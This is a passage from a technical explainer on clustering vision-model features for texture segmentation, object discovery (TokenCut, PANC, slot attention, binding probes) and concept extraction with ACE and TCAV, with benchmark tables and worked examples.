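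Mobahi and colleagues compared their method with six others on 100 test photographs from the original, 300-image version of the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset. Each image has about five hand-drawn segmentations, so they could also score each person's segmentation against the others. The table shows the boundary F-measure and the unadjusted Rand index for most of the methods. Higher scores are better.

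| Method | Boundary F-measure | Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.787 | 0.868 |
| Ultrametric contour maps | 0.706 | 0.796 |
| Coding length | 0.647 | 0.807 |
| Mean shift | 0.600 | 0.772 |
| Multiscale normalised cut | 0.590 | 0.742 |
| Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher | 0.579 | 0.770 |

Ultrametric contour maps, which build regions from detected contours, locate borders more accurately than coding-length segmentation but do not recover regions better. The F-measure is therefore more useful than the Rand index to an analyst who cares about exactly where a border runs.

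Coding length failed on camouflaged animals, shadows that split a single texture, and thin regions such as a spider's legs. It also did poorly on geometric patterns of lines or curves, because these don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Regular stripes are one such pattern, so real stripes may not separate as cleanly as those in the worked example.

### Why annotators disagree

The human score of 0.787 shows that people draw noticeably different borders on the same photograph. One person may outline a whole tree and another its separate branches, without either being wrong. BSDS500, the larger version of the dataset, also relies on hand-drawn outlines.

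Hand-traced segmentations differ partly for reasons that have little to do with perception. Vacher, Launay and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring uncertainty in human visual segmentation*, point out that smooth movements take less effort than abrupt ones, so people may draw smoother borders than they see. Annotators also differ in how much time and effort they spend. Because datasets like this don't record how much one person's segmentations vary between attempts, it's hard to separate personal differences from real ambiguity in the image.

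Their alternative replaces drawing with judgments about pairs of points. A participant looks at an image for 3 seconds, then sees two red circles on it for 300 milliseconds and reports whether they mark the same segment. From many such answers, the researchers estimate the probability that each point on a grid belongs to each segment. If two points have probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the predicted chance of a "same" answer is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The researchers choose the probabilities whose predictions best match all the answers.

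For eight photographs cropped from BSDS500, 64 participants in total gave 1,024 answers per image on a 16 by 16 grid. They chose their own level of detail. The fit allowed up to five segments but found three segments in six images and two segments in the others. In one photograph, people sometimes separated dry grass from the ground but more often grouped them together. Each map combines answers from eight people, so this variation could reflect differences between them as much as individual uncertainty.

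A test with artificial textures measured the uncertainty of each of 30 participants, in two groups of 15, as they judged images made of two patches of noise with different dominant orientations. When the orientations overlapped only a little, uncertainty was concentrated along the border. When they overlapped a lot, total uncertainty was significantly higher and spread across the image. People's answers also suggested that they gave the different orientations appropriate weight. *A Multimodal Framework for Understanding Perceptual Segmentation of Natural Scenes In Autism* reports uncertainty maps that looked similar across individuals, for both a photograph and a texture.

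A single hand-drawn outline doesn't show where people are unsure of the border between two textures. If a method puts the border a few pixels away from the outline in such a place, the F-measure may penalise it as heavily as an error on an obvious border. Scoring against outlines from several annotators reduces this problem but doesn't remove the effects of tracing.

### Mixtures on network features

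A mixture model also gives each position a probability of belonging to each segment, so its output has the same form as these human maps. *Flexibly Regularized Mixture Models and Application to Image Segmentation* (Vacher, Launay and Coen-Cagli, 2019) introduced FlexMM, a spatially smoothed mixture that gives every pixel its own prior probabilities for the clusters. After each round of fitting, FlexMM replaces each pixel's priors with a weighted average of the cluster memberships around that pixel.

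Suppose a pixel's features are twice as likely under texture A as under texture B, but the memberships of the surrounding pixels average 20% for A and 80% for B. Multiplying gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for A and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for B, so the pixel is 67% likely to belong to B. This smoothing removes isolated errors and, unlike pooling, doesn't mix the features. It can still erase a small region if it averages over too large an area.

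FlexMM can also share memberships between mixtures fitted to different layers of a network. Vacher and colleagues note that shallow layers represent texture while deep layers represent geometry and structure, so combining them might help where neither is enough alone.

The clusters can be Gaussian or Student-t. An early abstract, *Combining mixture models with linear mixing updates*, claimed that Student-t mixtures reached state-of-the-art boundary scores on natural images. The abstract of the FlexMM paper's 2022 revision describes a comparison between the two types but doesn't repeat this claim, so the claim alone is a weak reason to choose Student-t clusters.

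The choice of layer visibly affects the borders. *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* applies FlexMM to 12 photographs with 3 to 5 segments each. Features from an intermediate layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, gave meaningful segments, but features from a shallow layer disrupted the grouping. A shallow layer of AlexNet, an older network, also failed, even though its receptive fields were about as large as those of the intermediate VGG-19 layer. Receptive field size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The paper speculates that the extra nonlinear steps in VGG-19 make its features better at telling segments apart.

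The paper also cites an earlier study in which FlexMM reproduced how human segmentation of these 12 images develops over time. On a photograph that eight Berkeley annotators had outlined, the model was most uncertain along borders that largely matched their contours. This is encouraging, but a match on one example image is weaker evidence than a boundary score over a whole dataset. Different random starts led to the same segments for most images, but one image ended up with two clearly different maps.

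### When theory guarantees recovery

Zheng proves that clustering can recover texture regions under certain conditions. The clustering uses the autocovariance as its feature, which is the average product of pairs of pixels a fixed shift apart. In the striped image, with white as 1 and black as −1, a shift of 4 pixels to the right gives 1 for horizontal stripes and −1 for vertical stripes, where each pair has opposite colours. The autocovariance at this shift therefore separates the two textures, even though their average brightness is the same.

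The guarantee for k-means covers an n by n image with two textures, and windows 2√n + 1 pixels wide. It has three conditions:

1. Each texture is a stationary Gaussian Markov random field with a mean of zero. This means that its statistics are the same throughout the region, its pixel values jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, and each pixel depends directly only on its neighbours.
2. The textures differ enough. If Δ is the largest difference between their autocovariances at any shift, (log n)^β/(Δ²n) must approach zero as n grows, where β is a constant above 1.
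3. Windows that cross the border don't distort the features too much. The sum of their squared distortions must be at most n(log n)^β/24.

The share of misplaced pixels is then at most (log n)^β/(Δ²n), with a probability that approaches 1 as the image grows. Halving Δ, the difference between the textures, quadruples this limit. If two textures have the same autocovariances, Δ is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply, however different they look. Zheng expects that other features could extend the result to more complex textures, but doesn't prove it.

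The condition on border windows is strict. A border running from the top to the bottom of the image affects about 2√n positions in each of n rows, or 2n^1.5 in total. If the difference between the textures stays fixed, the total distortion grows at the same rate, which is faster than the permitted n(log n)^β, so a large enough image will break the condition. The guarantee therefore fits regions with short borders, or textures whose difference shrinks as the image grows, better than it fits two large, clearly different textures side by side, though k-means may still do well on those.

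A separate theorem covers textures that change gradually across a region, as a brick wall does when it recedes into the distance. The method adds each window's location to its features and uses single-linkage clustering, which groups two windows together if a chain of windows connects them and the features of each consecutive pair differ by less than a threshold. The theorem assumes that the texture changes slowly within each region and sharply across the boundary. With a suitable threshold, the probability that the method correctly labels every window lying wholly inside one region approaches 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee correct labels for windows that cross the boundary, so it doesn't establish the boundary's exact position.

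The method with the weaker assumptions did worse in experiments. Zheng combined photographs of textures into mosaics and measured the share of correctly labelled pixels, averaged over three mosaics of each type.

| Mosaic | Single-linkage | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| Two textures, straight border | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Two textures, circular border | 84.3% | 95.7% |
| Four textures, straight borders | 83.9% | 95.5% |

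K-means reached 98.2% and single-linkage 79.1% on synthetic noise with vertical streaks beside horizontal ones, which is similar to the striped image. These figures are probably optimistic for ordinary photographs, because the algorithms limited cluster sizes and included each pixel's location among the features. Both choices help a lot when the true border divides the image into equal halves, so the circular borders are a harder test.

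### Segment Anything and texture

SAM learned mostly from masks of objects and their parts, so it might divide a textured area into its elements, such as the pebbles of a beach, when the analyst wants the whole area. In *TextureSAM*, Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025) tested this with SAM's successor, SAM-2, and trained a version of it to rely more on texture.

TextureSAM was trained on labelled photographs in which the surfaces of objects had been replaced with textures from another dataset, while the labelled outlines stayed the same. One version trained on mild replacements that kept most of the original appearance. The other also trained on images where the new textures replaced the surfaces completely. Both versions were tested on 256 natural images with labelled texture borders.

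TextureSAM returned no masks for most images at SAM-2's default settings, so the paper used a denser grid of prompt points and accepted less stable masks. It also ran SAM-2 with these settings, which allows a fairer comparison. Mean IoU in the table is the average over labelled regions. For the "merged" columns, the paper combined all the predicted masks that overlapped a labelled region before computing IoU. The last column shows results on ordinary scenes with labelled objects and surfaces.

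| Model | Mean IoU, textures | ARI, textures | Merged mean IoU, textures | Merged mean IoU, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-2, default settings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| SAM-2, changed settings | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| TextureSAM, mild | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| TextureSAM, strong | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

TextureSAM did much better than SAM-2 without merging, but with the same settings and merging, its advantage almost disappeared. On synthetic images made only of textures, SAM-2 scored higher after merging, at 0.78 against TextureSAM's 0.71 and 0.70. This suggests that SAM-2 often finds the borders between textures but also draws many borders inside individual textures.

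The merged scores warrant some caution because the merging step uses the correct segmentation to decide which pieces belong together. Even a grid of tiny squares would score well under this rule, since the right squares can cover almost any region. An analyst without labels would have to merge SAM-2's pieces some other way, perhaps by comparing their texture features. TextureSAM reduces the need for merging, but its extra training lowers its scores on ordinary scenes.

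### Whether networks rely on texture

Cohen and colleagues conclude that SAM-2 has a shape bias, meaning that it relies more on the shapes of objects than on their surfaces. They contrast this with a 2019 finding that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They also cite evidence that vision transformers favour overall shape and can still recognise objects after extreme changes of texture. But training on small parts could also explain the fragmented masks, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

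Classification tests of this kind measure which cue decides the predicted class, not what the feature vectors contain. A transformer could classify an animal without using its fur and still encode the fur in its middle layers, where Dorszewski and colleagues found many channels for textures. Cohen and colleagues also mention work in which the wording of a prompt changed how far a vision-language model relied on shape, so the architecture doesn't entirely fix the bias. A "texture-biased" or "shape-biased" label is therefore a poor way to choose a model for clustering.

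### Matching the method to the border

The best starting point depends on what changes across the border.

| What changes at the border | Method to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Direction or scale of a simple pattern | K-means on pooled filter responses | Rounded corners and missing thin regions |
| Arrangement of elements with the same average response | Texton histograms | Too few textons, which merges different elements |
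| Colour and fine grain of irregular surfaces | Coding length | Shadows, and superpixels that cross the border |
| Texture that also changes gradually within each region | Single-linkage with location | A chain of similar windows across the border |
| Texture together with larger structure | FlexMM on an intermediate layer | Different results from other layers or random starts |

The evidence doesn't support a single ranking of these methods, because they were tested on different images and scored differently. Zheng used mosaics, Mobahi and colleagues used Berkeley photographs, and Cohen and colleagues used images labelled for texture. None of the three clustered DINOv2 or DINOv3 features. *Scale-free Texture Segmentation* compares hand-designed features directly with convolutional networks, but on fractal textures. Their patterns look similar at every scale, so the results may not apply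 to stripes or brickwork.

An analyst can fill part of this gap by making a mosaic from textures like those in the images under study. Because the true border is known, the analyst can use the ARI and boundary F-measure to test whether a model and layer separate the textures and how far the recovered border is from the true one. The mosaic should include a curved border that doesn't follow the patch grid. Both textures should also have the same average colour and brightness, because otherwise a good score may only show that the vectors encode colour.

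## Recovering objects and their parts

An object often contains several textures, and touching objects can have the same texture. Because clustering groups feature vectors by similarity, it tends to split a person where their shirt meets their jeans and to merge two golden retrievers lying side by side.

Changing the similarity threshold doesn't solve this. Suppose patches from the two dogs have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while shirt and jeans patches have 0.3. Any threshold low enough to join the shirt to the jeans also joins the dogs. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 puts both dogs in one cluster and the shirt and jeans in separate clusters. If the shirt, the jeans and each dog cover 10 patches apiece, no cluster has an IoU above 0.5 with the person or either dog, and the ARI is 0.44.

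Whether the merged dogs count as an error depends on the task. Semantic segmentation labels every position with a category, so one cluster for both dogs is correct. Instance segmentation needs a separate mask for each dog. A common fix is to split each cluster into connected pieces, but this separates the dogs only if there is a gap between them. It also cuts a dog in two if a fence post stands in front of it.

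### TokenCut, step by step

*Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces TokenCut, which finds one object per image without labels. TokenCut uses key vectors from the original DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. In each attention layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value from every token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first one receives.

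The method has five steps:

1. Take the key vector of every patch from the last layer. A 480 by 480 pixel image has 900 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. Give the pair an edge of weight 1 if the similarity is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise. The tiny weight keeps the graph connected.
3. Solve the relaxed normalised cut. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue gives each patch a number.
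4. Split the patches into two sides at the mean of these numbers.
5. Take the side that contains the largest absolute value as the foreground, keep the connected piece around that patch, and draw a box around it.

An image with 4 bird patches and 12 sky patches shows why the last step usually picks the object. Suppose patches of the same kind have edges of weight 1 to one another and to themselves. Each bird patch then has a total edge weight of 4 and each sky patch 12, so the two groups have volumes of 16 and 144. The eigenvector's entries must sum to zero when weighted by each patch's total edge weight, so the entry for each bird patch is nine times as large as the entry for each sky patch, with the opposite sign. If the bird patches get 0.9 and the sky patches −0.1, the mean over all patches is 0.15, which separates the two groups, and the bird patches have the larger absolute value.

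If the bird fills 12 patches and the sky 4, the same rule picks the sky. TokenCut therefore assumes that the object has weaker connections to the whole graph than the background. In real photographs, the object and background are linked, so size alone doesn't decide the result. *TokenCut* (2022), an extended version of the paper that adds video, describes deep spectral segmentation, a related eigenvector method, as less able to detect large objects.

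### Finding one object and finding all of them

The usual score for this task is CorLoc (correct localisation), the share of images in which the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with at least one labelled box. For two boxes 100 pixels square, a sideways shift of 30 pixels gives an IoU of 0.54, which counts as correct, but a shift of 40 pixels gives 0.43, which is too low. The table shows CorLoc in per cent on three collections of everyday photographs.

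| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective search, without DINO | 18.8 | 20.9 | 16.0 |
| Class token's attention map in DINO | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| TokenCut, then a trained detector | 71.4 | 75.3 | 62.6 |

LOST also builds a graph from DINO's features, but grows a region outwards from a seed patch with few links. LOST and TokenCut can be compared fairly because both used the same small DINO model. For the last row, Wang and colleagues trained a detector using TokenCut's boxes as labels. The threshold of 0.2 isn't critical on these datasets. On VOC 2007, CorLoc stayed between 67.4 and 68.8 for thresholds from 0 to 0.3.

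Under CorLoc, a photograph of four dogs gets a full score if one box is correct. AP50 is stricter because it measures average precision over all labelled objects, counting a detection as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Shi and Yang measured AP50 on VOC without requiring the correct category, and TokenCut scored only 6.7%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single prominent object, misses one of two overlapping objects, and can't handle occlusion.

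MaskCut extends the method to several objects. After finding one object, it masks that object in the affinity matrix and cuts again, which raised AP50 on VOC to 10.2%. CutLER, which includes MaskCut, then trains a detector on the resulting object masks, which raised AP50 to 36.9%. Shi and Yang used SAM to refine the results of the methods they compared, so these figures don't measure the cuts alone. Most of the gain came from training the detector, and a trained detector's output is poor evidence of what the frozen features contain.

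Repeating the cut also doesn't separate similar objects that touch. If the four bird patches in the example belonged to two birds side by side, the first cut would take both birds and mask them together.

### Telling the cut which object to find

TokenCut doesn't let the analyst specify which object to find. *PANC* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) takes patches from other images in which someone has marked the object and the background, adds them to the graph, and connects them to the new image's patches by similarity. The edge weight is exp(similarity/0.7), so similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 give weights of 3.1 and 1.3, whereas TokenCut would give both pairs a weight of 1.

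PANC also adds two nodes, called anchors, and connects the foreground examples to one and the background examples to the other. This penalizes cuts that separate examples with the same label. The new image's patches have no edges to the anchors, so the examples influence those patches only through similarity. The labels also determine which side is the foreground and where to split the eigenvector, so PANC doesn't need TokenCut's rule about absolute values.

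The next table gives the mean IoU in per cent. The first three datasets contain varied photographs, each with a prominent object. The others show birds (CUB), cracks in road surfaces (CFD) and skin lesions (HAM10000). The DINOv3 columns use the "huge" model for the first four datasets and a large model trained on satellite images for the last two.

| Dataset | Deep spectral, small DINO | TokenCut, small DINO | TokenCut, DINOv3 | PANC, DINOv3 |
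|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSSD | 64.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| DUTS | 47.1 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 66.5 |
| DUT-OMRON | 42.8 | 53.3 | 55.1 | 58.6 |
| CUB | 66.7 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 78.0 |
| CFD | 82.3 | 30.1 | 46.2 | 91.0 |
| HAM10000 | 78.4 | 67.5 | 55.4 | 78.8 |

Moving TokenCut from a small 2021 model to a much larger DINOv3 model added only 1 to 5 points on the four photograph datasets, which suggests that the method, not just the features, limits the result. PANC's examples added another 1 to 4 points. PANC's gains over TokenCut were much larger on cracks and skin lesions, but TokenCut is a weak baseline there. Deep spectral segmentation came within half a point of PANC on skin lesions, even though it used no examples and an older model.

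In a test on eight photographs that contained both people and dogs, examples of the right category raised the mean IoU from 35.6% without examples to 60.6% for people, and from 48.8% to 56.8% for dogs. Examples of the wrong category lowered it to 29.0% for people and 32.1% for dogs. The sample is very small, but the direction of these changes is what one would expect if the examples steer the cut. The target was every person or every dog in the image, so the test didn't require separating one dog from another.

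PANC needs labels but no training. It used 30 annotated images for the first three datasets and 5 for each of the others. A mask from PANC shows that the features can separate the object when an analyst specifies it, but not that the object is the most natural group in those features, which is closer to what TokenCut measures.

### Cutting all the layers at once

TokenCut uses one layer, which the analyst has to choose. Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023), in *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways from Spectral Clustering*, look for one grouping that suits every attention layer. They build an affinity matrix A for each layer from the match between queries and keys, then use gradient descent to find a table X, with a row of ten numbers for each position, that minimises

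average over A of |g(X)ᵀ D⁻¹A g(X) − 1| + ‖XᵀX − I‖

D holds the total affinity of each position, so every row of D⁻¹A sums to 1. The function g resizes X to the layer's grid. The first term is small when strongly linked positions have similar numbers. The second term discourages the ten columns from all becoming the same.

If four positions form two linked pairs, D⁻¹A replaces each number with the average of its pair. The column (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) doesn't change, so the product in the first term is 1 and the loss is 0. The column (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) becomes all zeros, so the product is 0 and the loss is 1. After the search, k-means on the rows of X produces the regions.

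Zhang and colleagues tested the regions on VOC by giving each one the label it overlapped most and computing the mean IoU. MAE in the table is a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images.

| Model | K-means, last layer | Normalised cut, last layer | All attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CLIP | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| MAE | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

For DINO, plain k-means on the last layer did nearly as well. The benefit was much larger for CLIP and MAE, so poor clusters from their last layers don't mean these models lack information about regions. Choosing labels by overlap inflates all the scores and doesn't penalize a method for splitting objects. The labels are categories, so covering two dogs with one region isn't penalized either. Using every layer isn't always best. On 200 images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the later (decoder)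 layers alone scored 0.80, compared with 0.75 for all layers.

The second part of the study compares two kinds of affinity in Stable Diffusion, this time across whole datasets: one matches queries with keys, and the other matches values with values. Clusters from the values matched category labels better, with a mean IoU of 25.4% on COCO-Stuff against 12.4% for queries and keys. When the researchers split each category into objects on the left and right of the image, queries and keys did better, at 10.1% against 5.1%. A linear model could also predict a patch's location more accurately from the query-key results.

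Zhang and colleagues call these the "what" and "where" pathways. "What" here means category, so clustering values alone would still group both dogs together. If the split holds in other transformers, an analyst should cluster values to find categories and keys to keep neighbouring patches together. However, the dataset-wide evidence comes from only one image generator.

### Slot attention

Slot attention, which the section on cluster numbers introduced, is close to a soft k-means with a trained network around it. Each slot is a vector that acts as a centroid. The match between a position and a slot is a scaled dot product of learned projections of the two. As in the von Mises-Fisher mixture, exponentials turn each position's matches into memberships that add up to 1 over the slots. A position with matches of 2, 1 and 0 has memberships of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the second match rises to 3, the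 first membership falls to 26%, although its own match hasn't changed. Slots therefore compete for positions, which they wouldn't in ordinary attention, where the weights add up to 1 over the positions instead.

A small learned network then updates each slot using the average of the positions' value vectors, weighted by membership. After a few rounds, a decoder reconstructs the image or its features from the slots, and the whole system is trained to reduce the reconstruction error. Two similar dogs can end up in different slots because the input includes each patch's position and the slots start from different values.

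Mixture-model variants give each slot a spread as well as a centre, which helps when some groups are more spread out than others, as with the hedge and the van. The slot's output then includes how much its members vary as well as their mean.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, credit slot-based methods with robust object representations on both synthetic and real images, but note that slot attention is an extra module outside the transformer, which makes it harder to scale and train. Slots also complicate interpretation, because if they separate two dogs in the features of a frozen DINOv2, the separation could come from the slot network's training. K-means on the same features trains no extra network, so its groups are easier to attribute to DINOv2.

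### Borders in CLIP's middle layer

Shi and Yang's border clusters in CLIP offer another way to separate touching objects. Removing the patches along the border between two oranges leaves each orange as a separate piece. They identify border clusters by dividing the area of the smallest box around each cluster by the cluster's own area. A ring one position wide along the edge of a 20 by 20 square covers 76 of the 400 positions in its box and scores 5.3, while a solid square scores 1. They discard pieces that score above 3, join the remaining ones that touch, and use SAM to refine the result. A thin diagonal object would also score high, so the rule could discard it by mistake.

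On VOC, CLIP's category maps refined by SAM had an AP50 of 2.2%. The full method, with border removal, reached 27.3%. When Shi and Yang replaced CLIP's middle-layer features with DINO's, AP50 fell to 6.1%. But they designed the method around CLIP's borders, so it was unlikely to suit DINO.

The comparison with DINOv2 consists of example images. With identical clustering settings, DINOv2's middle layer gave smoother, larger regions that followed categories, while CLIP's gave noisier regions with clear outlines around individual people. An analyst who wants clean category regions would therefore do better with DINOv2.

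Shi and Yang found the border effect only in convolutional versions of CLIP, and not in a version that averages the final features instead of pooling them with attention. The effect also depends on where k-means starts. Their method uses category names to locate likely objects, then places the starting centroids near the edges of those areas. Without this step, the borders were unreliable. The features must contain some information about borders for this to work, but ordinary k-means on the same layer may not reveal it.

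### Probes for "same object"

A model can represent two dogs separately even if no clustering method finds them. In the earlier centring example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) had a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the first entry encodes "dog" and the second encodes which dog, k-means will merge the two dogs once the image contains anything else. But multiplying only the second entries gives 1 for two patches of the same dog and −1 for patches of different dogs.

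Li and colleagues trained a probe to find such directions. For two patch vectors x and y, it computes

σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and training on labelled objects sets b and the matrices W₁ and W₂. Always answering "different" is right for 72.6% of pairs. The probe was right for 90.2% on the large DINOv2, 84.2% on a transformer trained with category labels, 82.9% on CLIP and 76.3% on MAE. It also beat a probe that first assigned each patch to a category, so category alone doesn't explain its accuracy.

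DINOv2's middle layers separated individual objects most clearly. The test image contained three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat. Early layers matched red surfaces, middle layers matched patches of the same car, and later layers grouped all the cars together. This is only one image, but it suggests that the last layer, which most clustering studies use, is poorly suited to finding individual objects.

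The model also seems to use this information. Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads, shuffled it among the patches of an image, and retrained a segmentation layer on the result. The mean IoU for individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing that part with its average over the patch's true object instead raised the score to 37.0%. The shuffled part may carry other information, and they don't claim to have established a causal link.

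### How far the signal reaches

High accuracy on random pairs can hide a weakness, because two patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer changes with distance. For patches of the same object in DINOv3, the average probability of "same object" was 0.74 within 3 patches and between 0.52 and 0.58 at 15 to 22 patches. Objects of different sizes gave similar curves. The probability P at a distance of d patches roughly follows

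P = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

On COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43 for DINOv3. The part that depends on distance therefore shrinks by 63% every 5.5 patches, or 88 pixels. CLIP gave a similar curve, with λ at 7.6. These lengths are approximate because they change with the type of probe. We should also expect some decline because neighbouring patches have similar vectors anyway. A floor of 0.43 is evidence of a long-range signal only if equally distant patches from different objects score lower.

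The probe did worst on large objects, recognising only 61.6% of same-object pairs in objects of 64 or more patches, compared with 97.5% in objects of 2 to 4. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to reject a pair from two objects of the same category, such as two dogs, than a pair from objects of different categories. This gap was largest in the middle layers of DINOv2 and in the earliest layer tested in DINOv3, so the best layer for separating objects probably differs between models too. Singal tested only four layers of each model and treats the pattern as preliminary.

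These results favour clustering methods that link nearby patches. K-means groups the two ends of a bus only if their features are similar, but a graph that links only nearby patches, where the signal is strongest, can connect the ends through the patches in between. However, one strong link between two touching dogs can merge them into a single cluster. Using the probe's output as the affinity might weaken such links, but neither study tests this, and the clustering would then depend on the object labels used to train the probe.

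### Parts inside an object

The same-object signal doesn't separate an object's parts. Singal's probe grouped a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with the rest of the mug as often as it grouped two patches elsewhere on the mug. Similarity between vectors is more useful for finding parts. Running k-means inside a mask of a whole person can split the shirt from the jeans, though the same split was a mistake when the aim was to find the person.

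The evidence that such clusters follow parts is encouraging but comes mostly from looking at examples. In photographs of people, Shi and Yang found CLIP clusters that lined up with noses, mouths, eyes, arms and hair, but they report no score. Zhang and colleagues found that query-key features in Stable Diffusion divided objects from top to bottom, so a cluster that covers heads in upright photographs might encode "upper end" rather than "head". Turning the image upside down tests this, although the model will have seen few such images in training.

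Clustering inside a mask also leaves few vectors. A dog that covers 40 patches averages 10 per cluster at k = 4, and a smaller dog may need an enlarged crop. Errors in the mask carry over to the parts. If TokenCut keeps only a person's shirt because the jeans blend into a dark sofa, no choice of k will recover the legs.

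## Turning clusters into concepts and testing them

To turn a cluster of vectors into a concept, researchers have to work out what its members have in common and whether the model uses it. ACE, a 2019 method that clusters superpixels by their activations, automates most of this work for one class of images at a time. Many later methods follow the same basic procedure but replace the steps that work badly.

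### ACE, step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes, using a convolutional classifier called Inception-V3. The method has seven steps for each class:

1. Take 50 training images and run SLIC on each one three times, to get 15, 50 and 80 segments. The three sizes should capture objects, parts and textures.
2. Put each segment on a grey background and resize it to the network's input size, ignoring its original proportions.
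3. Pass the segments through the network and record their activations at one late layer.
4. Run k-means on the activations with k = 25.
5. Keep the 40 segments nearest each centroid and drop the others.
6. Discard clusters that are too rare in the class.
7. Score the remaining clusters with TCAV, which measures their importance to the classifier.

ACE gets 145 segments from each image, so a class of 50 images has about 7,250 segments, and its 25 clusters average 290 each. ACE keeps only 40 segments per cluster, which leaves at most 1,000, or about 14% of the total. People therefore see only the most typical members of each cluster, which can make the clusters look more uniform than they are.

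Step 6 removes clusters such as one made of dozens of near-identical grass segments from a single lawn. It keeps a cluster that meets any of three rules: its segments come from more than half of the images, they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or there are more than twice as many segments as images. With 50 images, the last two rules require more than 50 and more than 100 segments, so they must use the cluster's size from before step 5 trims it to 40.

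These rules favor concepts that appear often. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so it passes easily, and only the TCAV score in step 7 shows that it is unimportant.

### Scoring a concept with TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for concepts that a person defines by collecting examples, such as photographs of striped objects. ACE instead uses the segments in a cluster as the examples.

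The analyst first trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept's examples from those of random images. The concept activation vector, v, has length 1 and is at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, pointing towards the concept. For each image x of the class, the sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the image's activations, h computes the class score from them, and ∇h is the gradient of that score. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 45 of 50 images, the score is 0.9.

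The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect, so 45 tiny increases count as much as 45 large ones. It can also be extreme for a meaningless concept, because even a random set of images produces a vector v. Suppose the rest of the network only averages the activations over positions and applies a linear classifier. The gradient is then the same for every image, so any v that isn't at right angles to it scores exactly 0 or 1.

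To guard against this, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect from a meaningless concept. A concept can pass this test without being important. For example, if the scores from 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is 4.5 standard errors above 0.5, so the result is highly significant even though the tendency is very weak. The repeats also reuse the same concept examples, so they don't test whether another run of k-means would have produced the same cluster.

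### ACE's human and removal experiments

Participants in Ghorbani and colleagues' intruder test were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters. In a second experiment, 30 participants saw four segments from one concept beside four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the segments from the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When participants described their choice in one word, the two most common words made up 77% of the answers. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". All of these words could be correct, so agreement depends partly on how specific people choose to be.

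To test importance, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new images from the same classes, cut them into segments and matched each segment to the concept with the most similar example. The network reached about 80% of its original accuracy when shown only the five most important concepts. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. These results support the importance of the top five concepts as a group, but provide little evidence about any one of them.

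The researchers also placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time. So for classes such as zebra, the network can often recognize the class from the pieces alone, although it may still use their arrangement in ordinary photographs.

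ACE sometimes returns the same concept several times. For one class it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes them or k = 25 is too high for that class. They also found some incoherent clusters, but never among a class's five most important.

### Objections to the segments

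Vielhaben and colleagues criticise ACE for drawing its segments without using the model, for resizing and padding them, and for needing so many hand-set rules to discard segments and clusters.

The padding matters because Inception-V3 learned from full photographs, not from isolated shapes on grey. Two segments with different contents could have similar activations because their outlines against the grey are similar. Resizing also distorts segments, so one that is 60 pixels wide and 20 high becomes square. But resizing let ACE group two car windows as one concept even though one was twice as large as the other.

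The hand-set rules are a problem mainly because they can remove a rare but important concept. If police dogs appeared in 5 of the 50 van photographs and strongly affected the prediction in those 5, ACE would probably discard the police dog cluster before TCAV could score it. An analyst can check for this by scoring the clusters before discarding any.

### Clustering the activations directly

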